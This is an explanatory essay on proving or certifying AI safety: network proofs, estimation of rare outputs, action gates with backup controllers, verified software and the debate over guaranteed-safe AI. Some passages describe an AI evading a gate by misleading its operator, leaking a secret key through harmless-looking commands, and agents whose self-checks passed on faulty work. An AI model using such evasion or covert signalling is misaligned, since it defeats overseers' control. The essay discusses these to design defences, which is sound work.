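The averaging trick lets a proof account for quantities that cancel. Suppose one part of the network contributes y and another contributes −y + z, where y is between 0 and 10 and z is between −0.1 and 0.1. The sum is never below −0.1. Minimising each part separately gives a bound of −10.1, because it uses y = 0 for the first part and y = 10 for the second. Moving the average of the second part, −y, into the first leaves 0 and z, and the bound becomes −0.1. Seeing that this will help requires knowing that the second part depends mainly on y.

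More faithful explanations also gave tighter bounds. Some proof strategies assume that attention depends only on the size of a number. Among proofs of about the same length, the bounds were tighter for models where this assumption was more accurate.

### Errors that a proof can't cancel

The main obstacle to scaling proofs to large networks is the part of a network that nobody can explain. Suppose 1,000 unexplained contributions are each either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random and independent, the total will usually be within 0.6 of zero. But a proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless someone can prove that the contributions don't all have the same sign.

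Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with one attention head. When they approximated each of the matrices that determine attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

A safety proof would also need far tighter bounds. Showing that a model fails on at most one input in a million requires a proved success rate of at least 99.9999%. The three-number proof leaves almost 5% of inputs unconfirmed, and it covers only inputs drawn uniformly at random, whereas attackers choose their inputs.

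Follow-up work has made some progress on small problems. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that a more detailed explanation of how networks learn group operations, a family of algebra tasks, gives a tighter bound without a longer proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses compact proofs to grade explanations, since a good explanation should produce a short proof of a tight bound.

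Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* outlines how to generate such proofs from a *crosscoder*, a network that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. The proof bounds the error in this description at each layer and how much the next layer can magnify it. If each of 12 layers could triple an error, an initial error of 0.001 could grow to more than 500.

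The resulting bounds are still vacuous for a full model but informative within a single layer. The paper identifies interactions between features as a source of error and shows how to reduce it. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature at each neuron typically accounted for 30% of the total feature strength. Retraining the crosscoder raised this to 80% but increased its reconstruction error by 20%.

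### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, wants to replace the worst-case assumption. Its *Research update* describes a *heuristic estimator*, a hypothetical algorithm for estimating mathematical quantities. The estimator builds on ARC's work on the *presumption of independence*, treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. For the 1,000 contributions above, it would estimate a total near zero, not 10.

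This gives up soundness. If an unnoticed backdoor makes all 1,000 contributions line up for one trigger phrase, the estimate will be badly wrong. A checker could confirm that the estimate was made according to the rules, but not that it is within any given distance of the true value. The rules are also unfinished. *Research update* rejects one way of formalising the idea that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable and leaves open what should replace it.

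The practical goal of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is to do at least as well as random testing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes an algorithm that would use an explanation of a network to estimate how often the network's outputs have some property. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard for people to read. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, calls it a conjecture that such an algorithm always exists.

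The best evidence so far comes from untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents a method for estimating the average output of wide, simple networks with random weights without running them. The method is more accurate than sampling in both theory and practice. ARC compares this result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, with training as the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director, who returned in 2026, calls its agenda "an ambitious bet".

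### Estimating how often rare outputs occur

Such estimates can measure failures that are too rare to find by ordinary testing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares two approaches on small transformers.

*Importance sampling* oversamples inputs that seem likely to cause the output, then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose one input in a million causes a failure, and the sampler picks such inputs 10,000 times as often as they would normally occur. A run of 1,000 samples should contain about ten failures. Each counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 10 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million.

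Activation methods fit a simple probability distribution to the numbers inside the network and calculate how often values drawn from it would produce a given output. In one set of results, the better importance sampler had the lowest average error score, 2.2, compared with 3.8 for the better activation method and 6.5 for a constant guess. However, importance sampling relies more on finding failures than on understanding the network.

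Both approaches can fail badly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no input that causes them, so it estimates their probability as zero. Activation methods tend to overestimate the probability, because extreme activations are more common than the simple distribution allows.

The paper also describes splitting a rare event into a series of more common steps. If a tenth of inputs reach a first warning level, a tenth of those reach a second, and so on for six levels, the event has a probability of one in a million, and a tester can estimate each step from a moderate number of samples. The resulting estimate can help a developer decide where to look for failures, but it isn't an upper bound, so it isn't enough on its own for a certificate that bounds the probability of harm.

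### Turning a network into code

More radically, Tegmark and Omohundro propose deploying ordinary code instead of the network. A language model could write the code itself, or another AI could extract the algorithm from the network's weights. They concede that a system may need human-level general intelligence before it can convert all of its own knowledge into code.

The evidence comes from cases much simpler than language models. *Opening the AI black box* (2024) presents a program that automatically converts simple algorithms learned by neural networks into Python, and calls this "a modest first step". Recovering an algorithm for a small puzzle falls far short of writing down everything a language model has learned about chemistry or human behaviour.

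A proof about the extracted code applies to the network only if somebody also proves that the two behave alike. The developer can avoid this second proof by deploying the code instead, but the code may be less capable. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) sets out conditions for accepting a program as an explanation of a network. The program's components should correspond to the network's, and swapping a component for its counterpart should have a negligible effect on the output. That may be good enough for an explanation, but a safety proof needs a bound on how much the outputs can differ.

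In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) changed the design of a GPT-2-scale network to make it easier to analyse and replaced selected attention heads with short programs that choose tokens by their identity and position. He then extracted a small circuit that determines whether a quotation closes with a single or a double quotation mark.

The solver proved that the circuit makes the right choice for all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Running the circuit on every prompt would also confirm this. The solver also proved that small changes to the circuit's final activations never alter the choice, which covers infinitely many cases for each prompt. The full set of checks took 67 seconds.

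The proof covers this modified circuit with the rest of the network switched off, and it compares only two possible tokens, so it does not establish what the complete model would write. Such simplifications are also fragile: on a similar task, choosing the right closing bracket, the extracted circuit was exact only when it kept all 144 attention heads.

Inserting a program also doesn't ensure that the network uses it. Somani found that ordinary retraining of a model with about 8,000 parameters restored performance by routing the computation around the new program. A proof about the program would then have been correct but irrelevant to the model's behaviour. For the larger model, he froze every parameter outside the program so that retraining couldn't create a bypass, but the frozen network might already have contained one.

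## Certifying outputs, actions and surrounding software instead of the model

None of these methods comes close to proving that everything a large language model might write meets a specification. But a developer can leave the model unverified and require a proof for each thing it produces, such as a program, an answer or a command to a machine. The model is then an untrusted prover, and the checker blocks any output that lacks a valid proof. A bad model therefore makes the system less useful but not less safe, as long as the trusted base is correct.

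### How proof-carrying code works

Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code applies this idea to programs. The host that will run a program first publishes a safety policy, which states what the program may assume and what it may do. When the host receives the program, it derives a statement from it called the *verification condition*, which, if true, guarantees that the program always obeys the policy. The supplier provides a proof of this statement, and once the host has checked the proof, it can run the program without monitoring.

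Suppose the program is a filter that inspects network packets. Each packet is n bytes long, where n is at least 64, and the policy allows the filter to read only bytes 0 to n − 1. The filter first reads byte 12. It then takes a number h between 0 and 15 from the packet and reads byte 14 + 4h.

The verification condition is that 12 < n and 14 + 4h < n for every permitted n and h. The first inequality always holds, but the second fails for a 64-byte packet with h = 13, because the filter would read byte 66. No proof exists, so the supplier has to change the program. If the filter makes the second read only when 14 + 4h < n, the condition for that read becomes "if 14 + 4h < n, then 14 + 4h < n", which is trivial to prove.

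Loops take more work because the host can't follow them through every possible number of iterations, so the supplier has to provide an invariant for each one. Rice's theorem is no obstacle for the host, because it rejects any program that comes without a valid proof and doesn't have to decide whether arbitrary programs are safe.

The policy in this example covers only memory, so a filter would pass even if it threw away every packet or let through exactly the packets it was supposed to block. Ruling out such filters requires a longer policy from the host and a longer proof from the supplier.

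The main obstacle has always been the work of writing proofs, and AI is reducing it. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes an AI-assisted proof about the borrow checker of the programming language Move. A borrow checker rejects programs that use references to data unsafely. The proof took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. The saving is a guess because nobody did the work both ways, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion that AI reduces the work.

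### Answers that come with a proof

The same arrangement works for answers to questions if a checker can recognise a correct answer. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains models to produce an answer and then convince a fixed checker that it is right.

The test problem was to find the largest number that divides two numbers. For 84 and 60 the answer is 12, and the model can prove it by also outputting 3 and −4. The checker confirms that 12 divides both 84 and 60, and that 3 × 84 − 4 × 60 = 12. Because of this equation, any number that divides both 84 and 60 must also divide 12, so no common divisor can be larger than 12.

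A small transformer trained on examples of accepted proofs nearly always found the right divisor but proved its answer for only about 60% of inputs. A user who accepted only proved answers would therefore have rejected many correct ones. Including intermediate steps in the training examples raised the share of inputs with proved answers to about 96%.

Amit and colleagues offer a much weaker guarantee for the model than for the checker. The model proves most of its answers on a particular distribution of questions, and that share may fall if users ask other questions. The checker's guarantee, that it rejects wrong answers, holds for every question and every model, including one trained to deceive it. In their general theory, the checker may also ask the model randomly chosen follow-up questions. It then has a small probability of accepting a wrong answer, which its designer can reduce by having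 it ask more questions.

### An action gate for a battery

An *action gate* is a checker that sits between an AI system and the machine it controls. Suppose an AI system schedules charging for a battery that currently holds 40 units of energy and must always stay between 20 and 100. For the next four hours, it proposes to add 30, add 20, remove 45 and remove 20. If the battery follows these commands exactly, its level will be 70, 90, 45 and then 25, so the gate approves the plan.

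Real batteries lose charge, and meters and chargers are imprecise. Suppose the world model allows an error of up to 4 units in each hour. The errors can add up, so the range of possible levels widens:

| Hour | Proposed change | Level without errors | Possible levels with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +30 | 70 | 66 to 74 |
| 2 | +20 | 90 | 82 to 98 |
| 3 | −45 | 45 | 33 to 57 |
| 4 | −20 | 25 | 9 to 41 |

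The level may now fall to 9, so the gate rejects the plan. If the AI changes the last step to −5, the final level will be between 24 and 56, and the plan passes. The last column is the certificate, which anyone can check with a few additions.

For the battery, the gate can easily work out the ranges itself. For a power grid with thousands of connected batteries and generators, finding a proof may be much harder than checking one, so the gate could require the AI to supply the proof.

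Refusing the whole plan is more cautious than necessary. The gate could approve one hour at a time and read the meter before each decision, so earlier errors would no longer matter. It would then allow the last step of −20 whenever the meter shows at least 44, because 44 − 20 − 4 = 20. But the battery would already have run three hours of the plan before the gate accepted or rejected the fourth, and something has to control the battery if the gate rejects it.

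### What happens after a refusal

Doing nothing can be unsafe. An idle battery at 22 units could drop to 18 within an hour, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air while its autopilot computes a better plan. A gate therefore needs a fallback already proved safe.

In the usual design, a *main controller*, which can be a neural network of any size, proposes actions, and a *monitor* allows or blocks them. When the monitor blocks an action, a simple *backup controller* takes over. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha calls this the Simplex architecture and gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777's normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller used the older control laws of the Boeing 747.

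For the battery, the backup controller can add 4 units an hour when the level is below 60 and remove 4 units otherwise. Below 60, the level then rises by between 0 and 8 units, so it can't fall below 20. At 60 or above, it falls by between 0 and 8 units, so it can't exceed 100. The range from 20 to 100 is therefore an invariant under the backup controller.

The monitor allows the AI's next action only if every possible resulting battery level is between 20 and 100. If the monitor blocks the action, the backup controller acts for that hour. Either way the battery stays within its limits, and the same argument applies an hour later. The proof doesn't depend on the AI, so the developer can fine-tune the AI or replace it with another model without invalidating the certificate.

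The proof relies on the backup having enough power. If it could add only 3 units an hour, a battery at 20 might lose a unit every hour, and no monitor could keep it safe indefinitely. If the backup has enough power but takes an hour to start, and the battery sits idle meanwhile, the monitor has to keep the level between 24 and 96 before the switch. It would then reject the original plan in its second hour, when the level could reach 98.

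One could likewise use Mitsch and colleagues' rule for the warehouse robot to restrict a neural network's actions and keep the proof of passive safety, provided the robot never does anything more dangerous between decisions than the proof allows.

All this protects against harm but doesn't ensure that the system is useful. If the AI proposes only bad plans, the battery will hover around 60 units and be of little use. A buyer who also needs a minimum supply of power has to include it in the specification, and the backup controller then has to deliver it. The backup may then no longer be simple, and the buyer might reasonably question whether the AI is needed.

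### When several world models are plausible

The battery's gate assumed that the hourly error never exceeds 4. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a *probabilistic guardrail* for cases where the correct world model is uncertain. The guardrail estimates the risk of each action under many hypotheses and blocks the action if the risk may be too high.

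Suppose the guardrail considers three explanations of the battery's past behaviour and may allow a risk of at most 1%:

| Hypothesis | Probability given the data | Risk of the proposed action |
|---|---|---|
| Battery is healthy | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| Battery is ageing | 0.09 | 2% |
| Meter is faulty | 0.01 | 50% |

The average risk is 0.77%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action. But if the meter is faulty, the action has a 50% chance of causing harm. The cautious version uses the highest risk among the hypotheses that are still plausible, which is that 50%, and blocks the action.

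The guardrail needs a rule for when a hypothesis is improbable enough to ignore. Suppose the true hypothesis had a probability of at least 0.1 before any data arrived. Misleading data can reduce this probability, but there is at most a 1% chance that it ever falls below 0.001. This is because one divided by the probability of the true hypothesis is a supermartingale, like the certificates for the four-state robot. It starts at 10 or less, so the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 10/1,000. A guardrail that considers every hypothesis above 0.001 will therefore always include the true one, with at least 99% probability. The data don't have to be independent, which matters because an AI system's own actions affect what it observes.

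The theorem holds, but its conditions are hard to meet. The true hypothesis has to be on the list, and nobody knows how probable it was at the start. If it started at one in a million, the threshold for the same guarantee would be one in a hundred million, and many far-fetched hypotheses could then block ordinary actions. The guardrail also needs correct probabilities. For any realistic set of hypotheses, a neural network would have to estimate them, and the theorem doesn't cover errors in those estimates. Bengio and colleagues list these as open problems. For now, the result is better read as a design for a cautious guardrail than as a way to produce certificates.

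### Proofs about the surrounding software

A gate is also a program, so it can have bugs. If a bug lets the AI change the lower limit from 20 to 0 in memory, the proof about the battery no longer applies. But a gate and the operating system under it are ordinary software, which engineers can specify much more completely than they can a neural network.

The classic example is seL4, a small operating system kernel that isolates programs from one another. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as specified. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years, including work on tools that later projects could reuse. The first version relied on the assumption that the compiler correctly translated the C code into machine code. Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed most of the need for this assumption in 2013.

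The American defence research agency DARPA then tested this kind of software against attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. Engineers rebuilt the mission computer of one test vehicle, an unmanned Boeing helicopter, on seL4. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) reports that attackers who started with control of the unverified camera software could not break out into the rest of the system. Verified software can confine an untrusted AI agent in the same way, by limiting which files, networks and devices it can reach.

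The effort needed for such proofs may now be falling sharply. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, November 2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. The agents, part of a system called AlphaProof Code, act as the prover, and Lean checks their work.

Libnanews' *Signal* describes what the proof covers. The program is libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol, compiled for Linux on a 64-bit ARM processor. Two components matter most:

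- **PQXDH** lets two people agree on a shared secret, even if one of them is offline at the time.
- **The Triple Ratchet** keeps changing the keys during a conversation, so that a stolen key exposes as few messages as possible.

The theorems cover confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain kinds of compromise. They assume the low-level cryptographic operations are sound, so the proof doesn't rule out flaws in them. They also don't cover the rest of the app. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* notes that the proof probably wouldn't catch a malicious version of the app with extra code that copies people's messages.

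The proof is about 6.5 million lines long. According to Tom's Hardware, roughly 1.2 million lines deal with the reasoning behind the protocol, and 5.3 million show that the machine code matches the protocol. Because the proof is about the machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler. Libnanews reports that people still have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and the description of how the machine works. A small team could read that many lines carefully, but it is far more than the few hundred that Dalrymple and colleagues had in mind for a proof checker. An error in the description of a single processor instruction could make the result false for real phones.

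According to DeepMind, as quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), human experts reviewed every specification. The agents then wrote the proofs, audited them, and picked out 1% of the codebase for people to look at again. This last step saves a lot of time, but it lets the agents influence what people examine. It would be safer for a simple program to list every definition that the final theorems depend on, and for people to read those definitions.

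To test the method, the researchers reintroduced two previously fixed defects into a copy of the code. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is more informative than failing to find a proof of security, which would have left the code's security unknown. It also shows that the specifications are strict enough to exclude these two defects. However, the test covered only two defects, and the researchers knew about both in advance.

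The whole project took four weeks. This isn't directly comparable to the 20 years that Tom's Hardware gives for seL4, because that figure is in person-years, while four weeks is calendar time for an unstated number of people and agents. The team also had a head start. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that earlier projects had already verified smaller parts of Signal's code, and that Google would not reveal what the analysis cost. Some of that earlier work came from Signal Shot, a public effort by Signal, Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation, where Tegmark is involved. Even so, a proof of this size would not have been possible in a month a few years ago.

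Kohli and Chaudhuri also say, in remarks quoted by ETV Bharat, that nobody had formally verified the implementation of such a widely deployed protocol before, with or without AI. The words "widely deployed" matter because Protzenko and colleagues published a verified implementation of Signal's protocol in 2019, though they had written that code specifically to be verified. AlphaProof Code worked on code that people already use, which is usually harder to verify.

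DeepMind's researchers report that they spent most of their effort on specifications. Tom's Hardware quotes their conclusion that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, Chaudhuri told Wired that he doesn't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to taking an exam you wrote yourself.

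*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives a good illustration of his worry. In this project, AI agents (mostly Claude Opus 5.5) wrote checkers for the output of logic solvers, along with proofs that the checkers were correct. Three of the checkers came to about 87,000 lines of code between them. The agents' own checks passed every time, including when the work was wrong:

- A validation tool reported complete success, although its definitions allowed a false proof through.
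- The tests of a parser, the part that reads the input, passed even for three deliberately broken versions that could lead to false results.
- One checker had a valid proof of correctness but could still print the wrong verdict, because the proof didn't cover the code that prints it.

Other checks found all three faults. These checks included independent review, comparing the results of separate programs on the same inputs, and planting errors to see whether the tests caught them. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* doesn't try to determine whether the agents made honest mistakes or gamed the tests. Its design doesn't depend on the answer, because it counts only evidence that the agents can't influence.

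### Where the approach stops

A gate can check only what passes through it. Suppose the battery's AI also writes messages to the operator, and wrongly tells her that the meter reads ten units too low. After she recalibrates it, the gate calculates every range from the wrong starting level and approves plans that empty the battery. The gate doesn't catch the problem because no command broke a rule and the world model has no variable for what the operator believes.

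The developer could remove the message channel and let the AI send only commands and proofs. That is sensible for controlling a battery but impossible for a chatbot, whose purpose is to tell people things. A proof about either advice or persuasion would need a detailed world model of the reader. A rule about the text alone, such as a ban on certain instructions, is easier to enforce, but permitted wording can often convey the same advice.

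Many individually acceptable actions can also add up to harm. If 10,000 batteries start charging in the same minute, they may overload the local grid, even though each battery's gate correctly approved its own plan. A gate for the whole fleet could cap the total load, because someone has foreseen this danger and can express it as a numerical limit.

Other cases are harder to specify. Suppose the AI knows a 128-bit secret key and can choose each hour between adding 10 units and adding 11. Each choice can signal one bit, so anyone watching the electricity meter could read the whole key in less than six days, even though every command and every daily plan is harmless. To rule this out, the specification would have to require that the commands stay the same whatever the key is. Establishing that property depends on comparing different possible histories, so a gate can't do it by examining a single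 plan.

Many outputs have no formal specification. If a model summarises a patient's medical notes for a new doctor, a checker can confirm that every drug and dose in the summary also appears in the notes. But the summary could pass this check and still leave out that the patient stopped taking one of the drugs last month. A developer can keep adding rules for such omissions without ever fully defining a good summary. The developer can still certify that the listed drugs and doses appear in the notes, as long as they state clearly that the certificate covers nothing else.

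## Auditing the assumptions behind a certificate

Even if two checkers accept the warehouse robot's certificate and its hashes match the files on the robot, the owner doesn't know whether the proof's assumptions hold in the warehouse. Ammann expects checking such assumptions to become the main job for people, because as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions behind them.

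An auditor can work through those assumptions in order. The example here is the four-state robot, whose certificate limits the chance of contact to 0.12% per delivery.

### Restate the claim in plain words

The auditor should first write out what the formal statement means, before reading the supplier's description. For the robot, the result might be: "If a delivery starts in an open aisle and events follow the probabilities in the table, the chance that the robot touches someone while it is moving during that delivery is at most 0.12%."

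A brochure that says "certified 99.88% safe" leaves out the certificate's starting point, table and time limit. Over a shift of 300 deliveries, the certificate allows up to a 30% chance of at least one contact.

### List the trusted base

The next step is to write down everything that must be right and ask for evidence of each item. The passive safety proof by Mitsch and colleagues depends on physical quantities, so its list would include these:

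| What must be right | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A second checker's verdict and a list of the axioms used |
| The robot runs the certified files | Hashes that the owner has recomputed |
| Nobody moves faster than V | Speed recordings from this warehouse |
| The brakes slow the robot by at least b | Brake tests with a full load and worn pads |
| The controller decides at least every ε seconds | Timing logs from the robot's own computer |

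The auditor should also work out how much each number matters. If worn pads reduce the braking from 2 to 1.5 m/s², the robot moving at 2 m/s needs a gap of 3.93 metres, instead of 3.03, before it may accelerate. The software will still use 3.03 metres unless somebody updates it.

### Try cases that should fail

A specification may omit accidents that everybody would want it to forbid. The auditor can collect real accidents and near misses from people who work in warehouses, then check whether the specification counts each as a violation. For passive safety, the results might be:

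- **The robot drives into someone.** This is a violation.
- **It stops in front of a fast cart, which hits it.** This is allowed.
- **It knocks a shelf, and a box falls on someone.** This is allowed.
- **A long load sticks out and hits someone.** This is a violation only if the model measures distance from the load and not from the robot's body.

The owner can then ask for a stronger specification or accept the gap and record it. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using narrow AI systems to look for such gaps by generating surprising consequences of a specification.

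The auditor should also test the verifier on systems known to be faulty, as DeepMind's researchers did when they put two old defects back into Signal's code. If the verifier certifies a robot that never brakes, something is wrong with the claim, the model or the verifier.

### Look for claims that are empty

Suppose the supplier's table gives the robot a probability of 0 of coming near a person, instead of 0.1. The supermartingale can then be 0 in the aisle. Both inequalities hold, every checker accepts the certificate, and it proves that a robot starting in the aisle never touches anyone. Logicians call such a claim *vacuous* because it holds only because people never enter the aisle in this model, and it would hold equally for a robot without brakes.

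Contradictory assumptions have the same effect. A model might include one assumption that nobody is within five metres when a delivery starts and another, added to represent a busy warehouse, that somebody is always within four. No starting state satisfies both, so every claim about "all permitted starting states" is true, including the claim that the robot always hits someone.

An auditor can detect these problems by testing whether the prover can prove claims that should be false. If it can prove that every delivery ends in a collision, the assumptions probably contradict each other. If it can prove safety for a controller that always accelerates, the original proof didn't depend on the controller. The auditor should also check that the model allows a case where a person steps in front of the robot and the robot brakes. If it doesn't, the safety claim leaves out the situation the owner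 cares about most.

Some models exclude only some of the dangerous situations. For example, a model may let people enter the aisle but assume that they always step aside. To find such assumptions, the auditor can remove them one at a time and rerun the prover. If the proof fails without the assumption that people step aside, the auditor needs good evidence that they do.

### Compare the world model with data

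How a world model was made affects how much checking it needs. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is level 1. At level 3, human experts have audited the whole model, and at level 4, somebody has proved that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the claim holds in every possible world. One certificate can combine several levels, for example by using a stronger model for the sensors than for the people.

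The four-state table could reach level 3 at best, so the owner should compare it with the logs. Suppose they contain 2,000 moves from the open aisle, and the robot came near a person in 260 of them. The table predicts 200, give or take 27, so it is almost certainly wrong for this warehouse.

The old certificate fails at the observed rate of 0.13 because the expected next value of V in the aisle is 0.13 × 0.012 = 0.00156, which is more than 0.0012. But the supplier can still prove the original claim, which allowed a risk of 0.2%. If V is 0.002 in the aisle and 0.0125 near a person, both inequalities hold for any encounter rate up to 0.16.

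Absolute limits are harder to support with data, because a single exception refutes them and no number of observations can rule one out. If the sensors record 5,000 people and none exceeds 1.5 m/s, the owner can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.06% of people move faster than that. A robot that passes 300 people a day could still meet someone over the limit about every six days. The recordings may also not include a fire alarm, when many people run at once.

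### Add the model's error to the proved bound

Suppose a delivery lasts 100 seconds, which is 1,000 control decisions, and at each decision there is a 0.0001 probability of an event that the world model excludes. The probability of at least one such event during the delivery is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

The proof doesn't cover those deliveries, and in the worst case all of them end in contact. The owner can therefore conclude only that the chance of contact is at most 9.5% + 0.12%, or about 9.6%, which is 80 times the figure on the certificate.

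A better proof would hardly help, since even a proved bound of zero would leave a total of 9.5%. Making the model ten times as reliable would reduce the total to about 1.1%. To keep the total below 0.2%, the model would have to fail no more than 0.8 times per million decisions. Showing that it does, with 95% confidence, would take more than 100 hours of driving without a failure if the decisions were independent, which they aren't if people run only during fire alarms.

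If only one in fifty of the model's failures led to contact, they would add about 0.2% to the bound instead of 9.5%. But the owner would need separate evidence for the one-in-fifty rate.

Making the model more conservative also reduces the error rate. If the model's speed limit for people is 3 m/s, most runners no longer violate it. The robot then has to keep a gap of 4.76 metres at full speed, so it will deliver more slowly.

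### Monitor the assumptions in operation

An audit describes the warehouse at the time of the audit, and the warehouse may change later. A *runtime monitor* compares sensor readings with what the world model allows and switches to a backup controller if they don't match. It could track how fast people move, how well the robot's brakes work and how often the robot meets someone.

A monitor may detect a violated assumption too late to prevent a collision, as with the person who ran at the robot from 3.1 metres away. The designer can avoid this by leaving a margin, for example by proving safety for people who move at up to 3 m/s and stopping the robot whenever anyone exceeds 2 m/s. The proof then still applies while the robot stops.

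### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

A careful audit may be feasible for one warehouse, but critics doubt it can work for the most serious risks from AI. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in its landing software but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk, according to one analysis. Dickson concludes that proofs about AI systems will at best cover rough approximations of the world over short periods.

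Ammann replies that an over-approximation can be correct without being exact, as when a model states only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. Dickson objects that nobody can measure the starting state of a human body or brain in enough detail. Google researchers produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping a millionth of one brain. Ammann gives the same answer here, since a proof that covers a range of starting states requires knowing only that range.

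This works as long as the range stays narrow. In a chaotic system, a small range can quickly grow until it includes harmful states, and the proof fails. Ammann accepts this limit and recommends the approach for fields that scientists understand well and that chaos doesn't dominate, such as power grids and supply chains.

One of her examples shows how much work remains even there. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, but nobody had proved a limit on its error, which a safety proof would need.

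The disagreement is sharper in biology. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body for years, while in 2022 the most advanced simulations covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann instead proposes checking whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell, and refusing to make the virus if one could. This cautious test would also block some useful gene therapies, and she says it is too hard for current technology. It covers only infection, whereas Dickson mentions that somebody could insert harmful DNA directly into human cells.

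Steve Omohundro suggests a narrower claim in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show that the synthesis machine can't make any others. This is much easier to prove because it leaves the biology to the board. It is also much weaker than "this machine can't make anything harmful", because the board may be wrong.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a world model does not remove the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit.

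These positions are closer than they seem, because much of the audit above is threat modelling. The proof adds a guarantee that if a system with a valid proof of "no contact" touches someone, at least one assumption on the auditor's list must be false, whereas an ordinary list of threats may have missed the cause.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is less convincing because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might choose. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in weights that nobody can audit.

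Dickson's remaining objection to physical guarantees is that nobody can tell whether a given machine matches the one described in the proof. Hashes and attestation largely solve this for software, but they can't detect a worn brake or a dirty sensor. Dickson is right that certificates for physical systems need ongoing inspections.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Dickson doubts that anyone can define misinformation precisely enough for a proof, because even a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context. Ammann largely concedes the point. She doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Where it does apply, she would specify which states a system must avoid in one use, rather than try to define everything people value.

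In a comment on her reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but current and future AI in general to argue that they are necessary. This is a serious problem for the broader case, because a verified controller for a power grid doesn't limit what a general-purpose model tells its users.

Ammann answers that narrow guarantees can still reduce the damage a rogue AI or a malicious person could do, by making software, power and water supplies harder to attack. That is a good reason to develop such guarantees, but making the world better able to withstand dangerous AI is different from proving that the AI is safe.

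He also writes that monitoring "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but a certificate is conditional on its world model, and the monitor checks part of that condition.

Ammann has a more specific answer to the problem of hidden messages, such as the secret key that the battery's AI could reveal by choosing between 10 and 11 units. The AI would have to prove that its plan is the only one that satisfies the specification. It could then only give that plan or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. For the battery, the specification might require the cheapest plan and include a rule for breaking ties.

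Commenters pointed out that the AI might still send signals through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses. They also said it is unclear how much valuable work consists of problems with a provably unique solution.

### Will proofs arrive in time?

Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help find proofs, but considered modelling and specification the harder parts. Dickson argued that experts have already spent millions of hours on those, and that a human-level AI would only add more experts. Dickson therefore expected major help only from a superintelligent AI, when it would be too late.

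Ammann replied that AI assistants could help experts write and criticise models much sooner, as they already help programmers. She also noted that the success rate of AI provers on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

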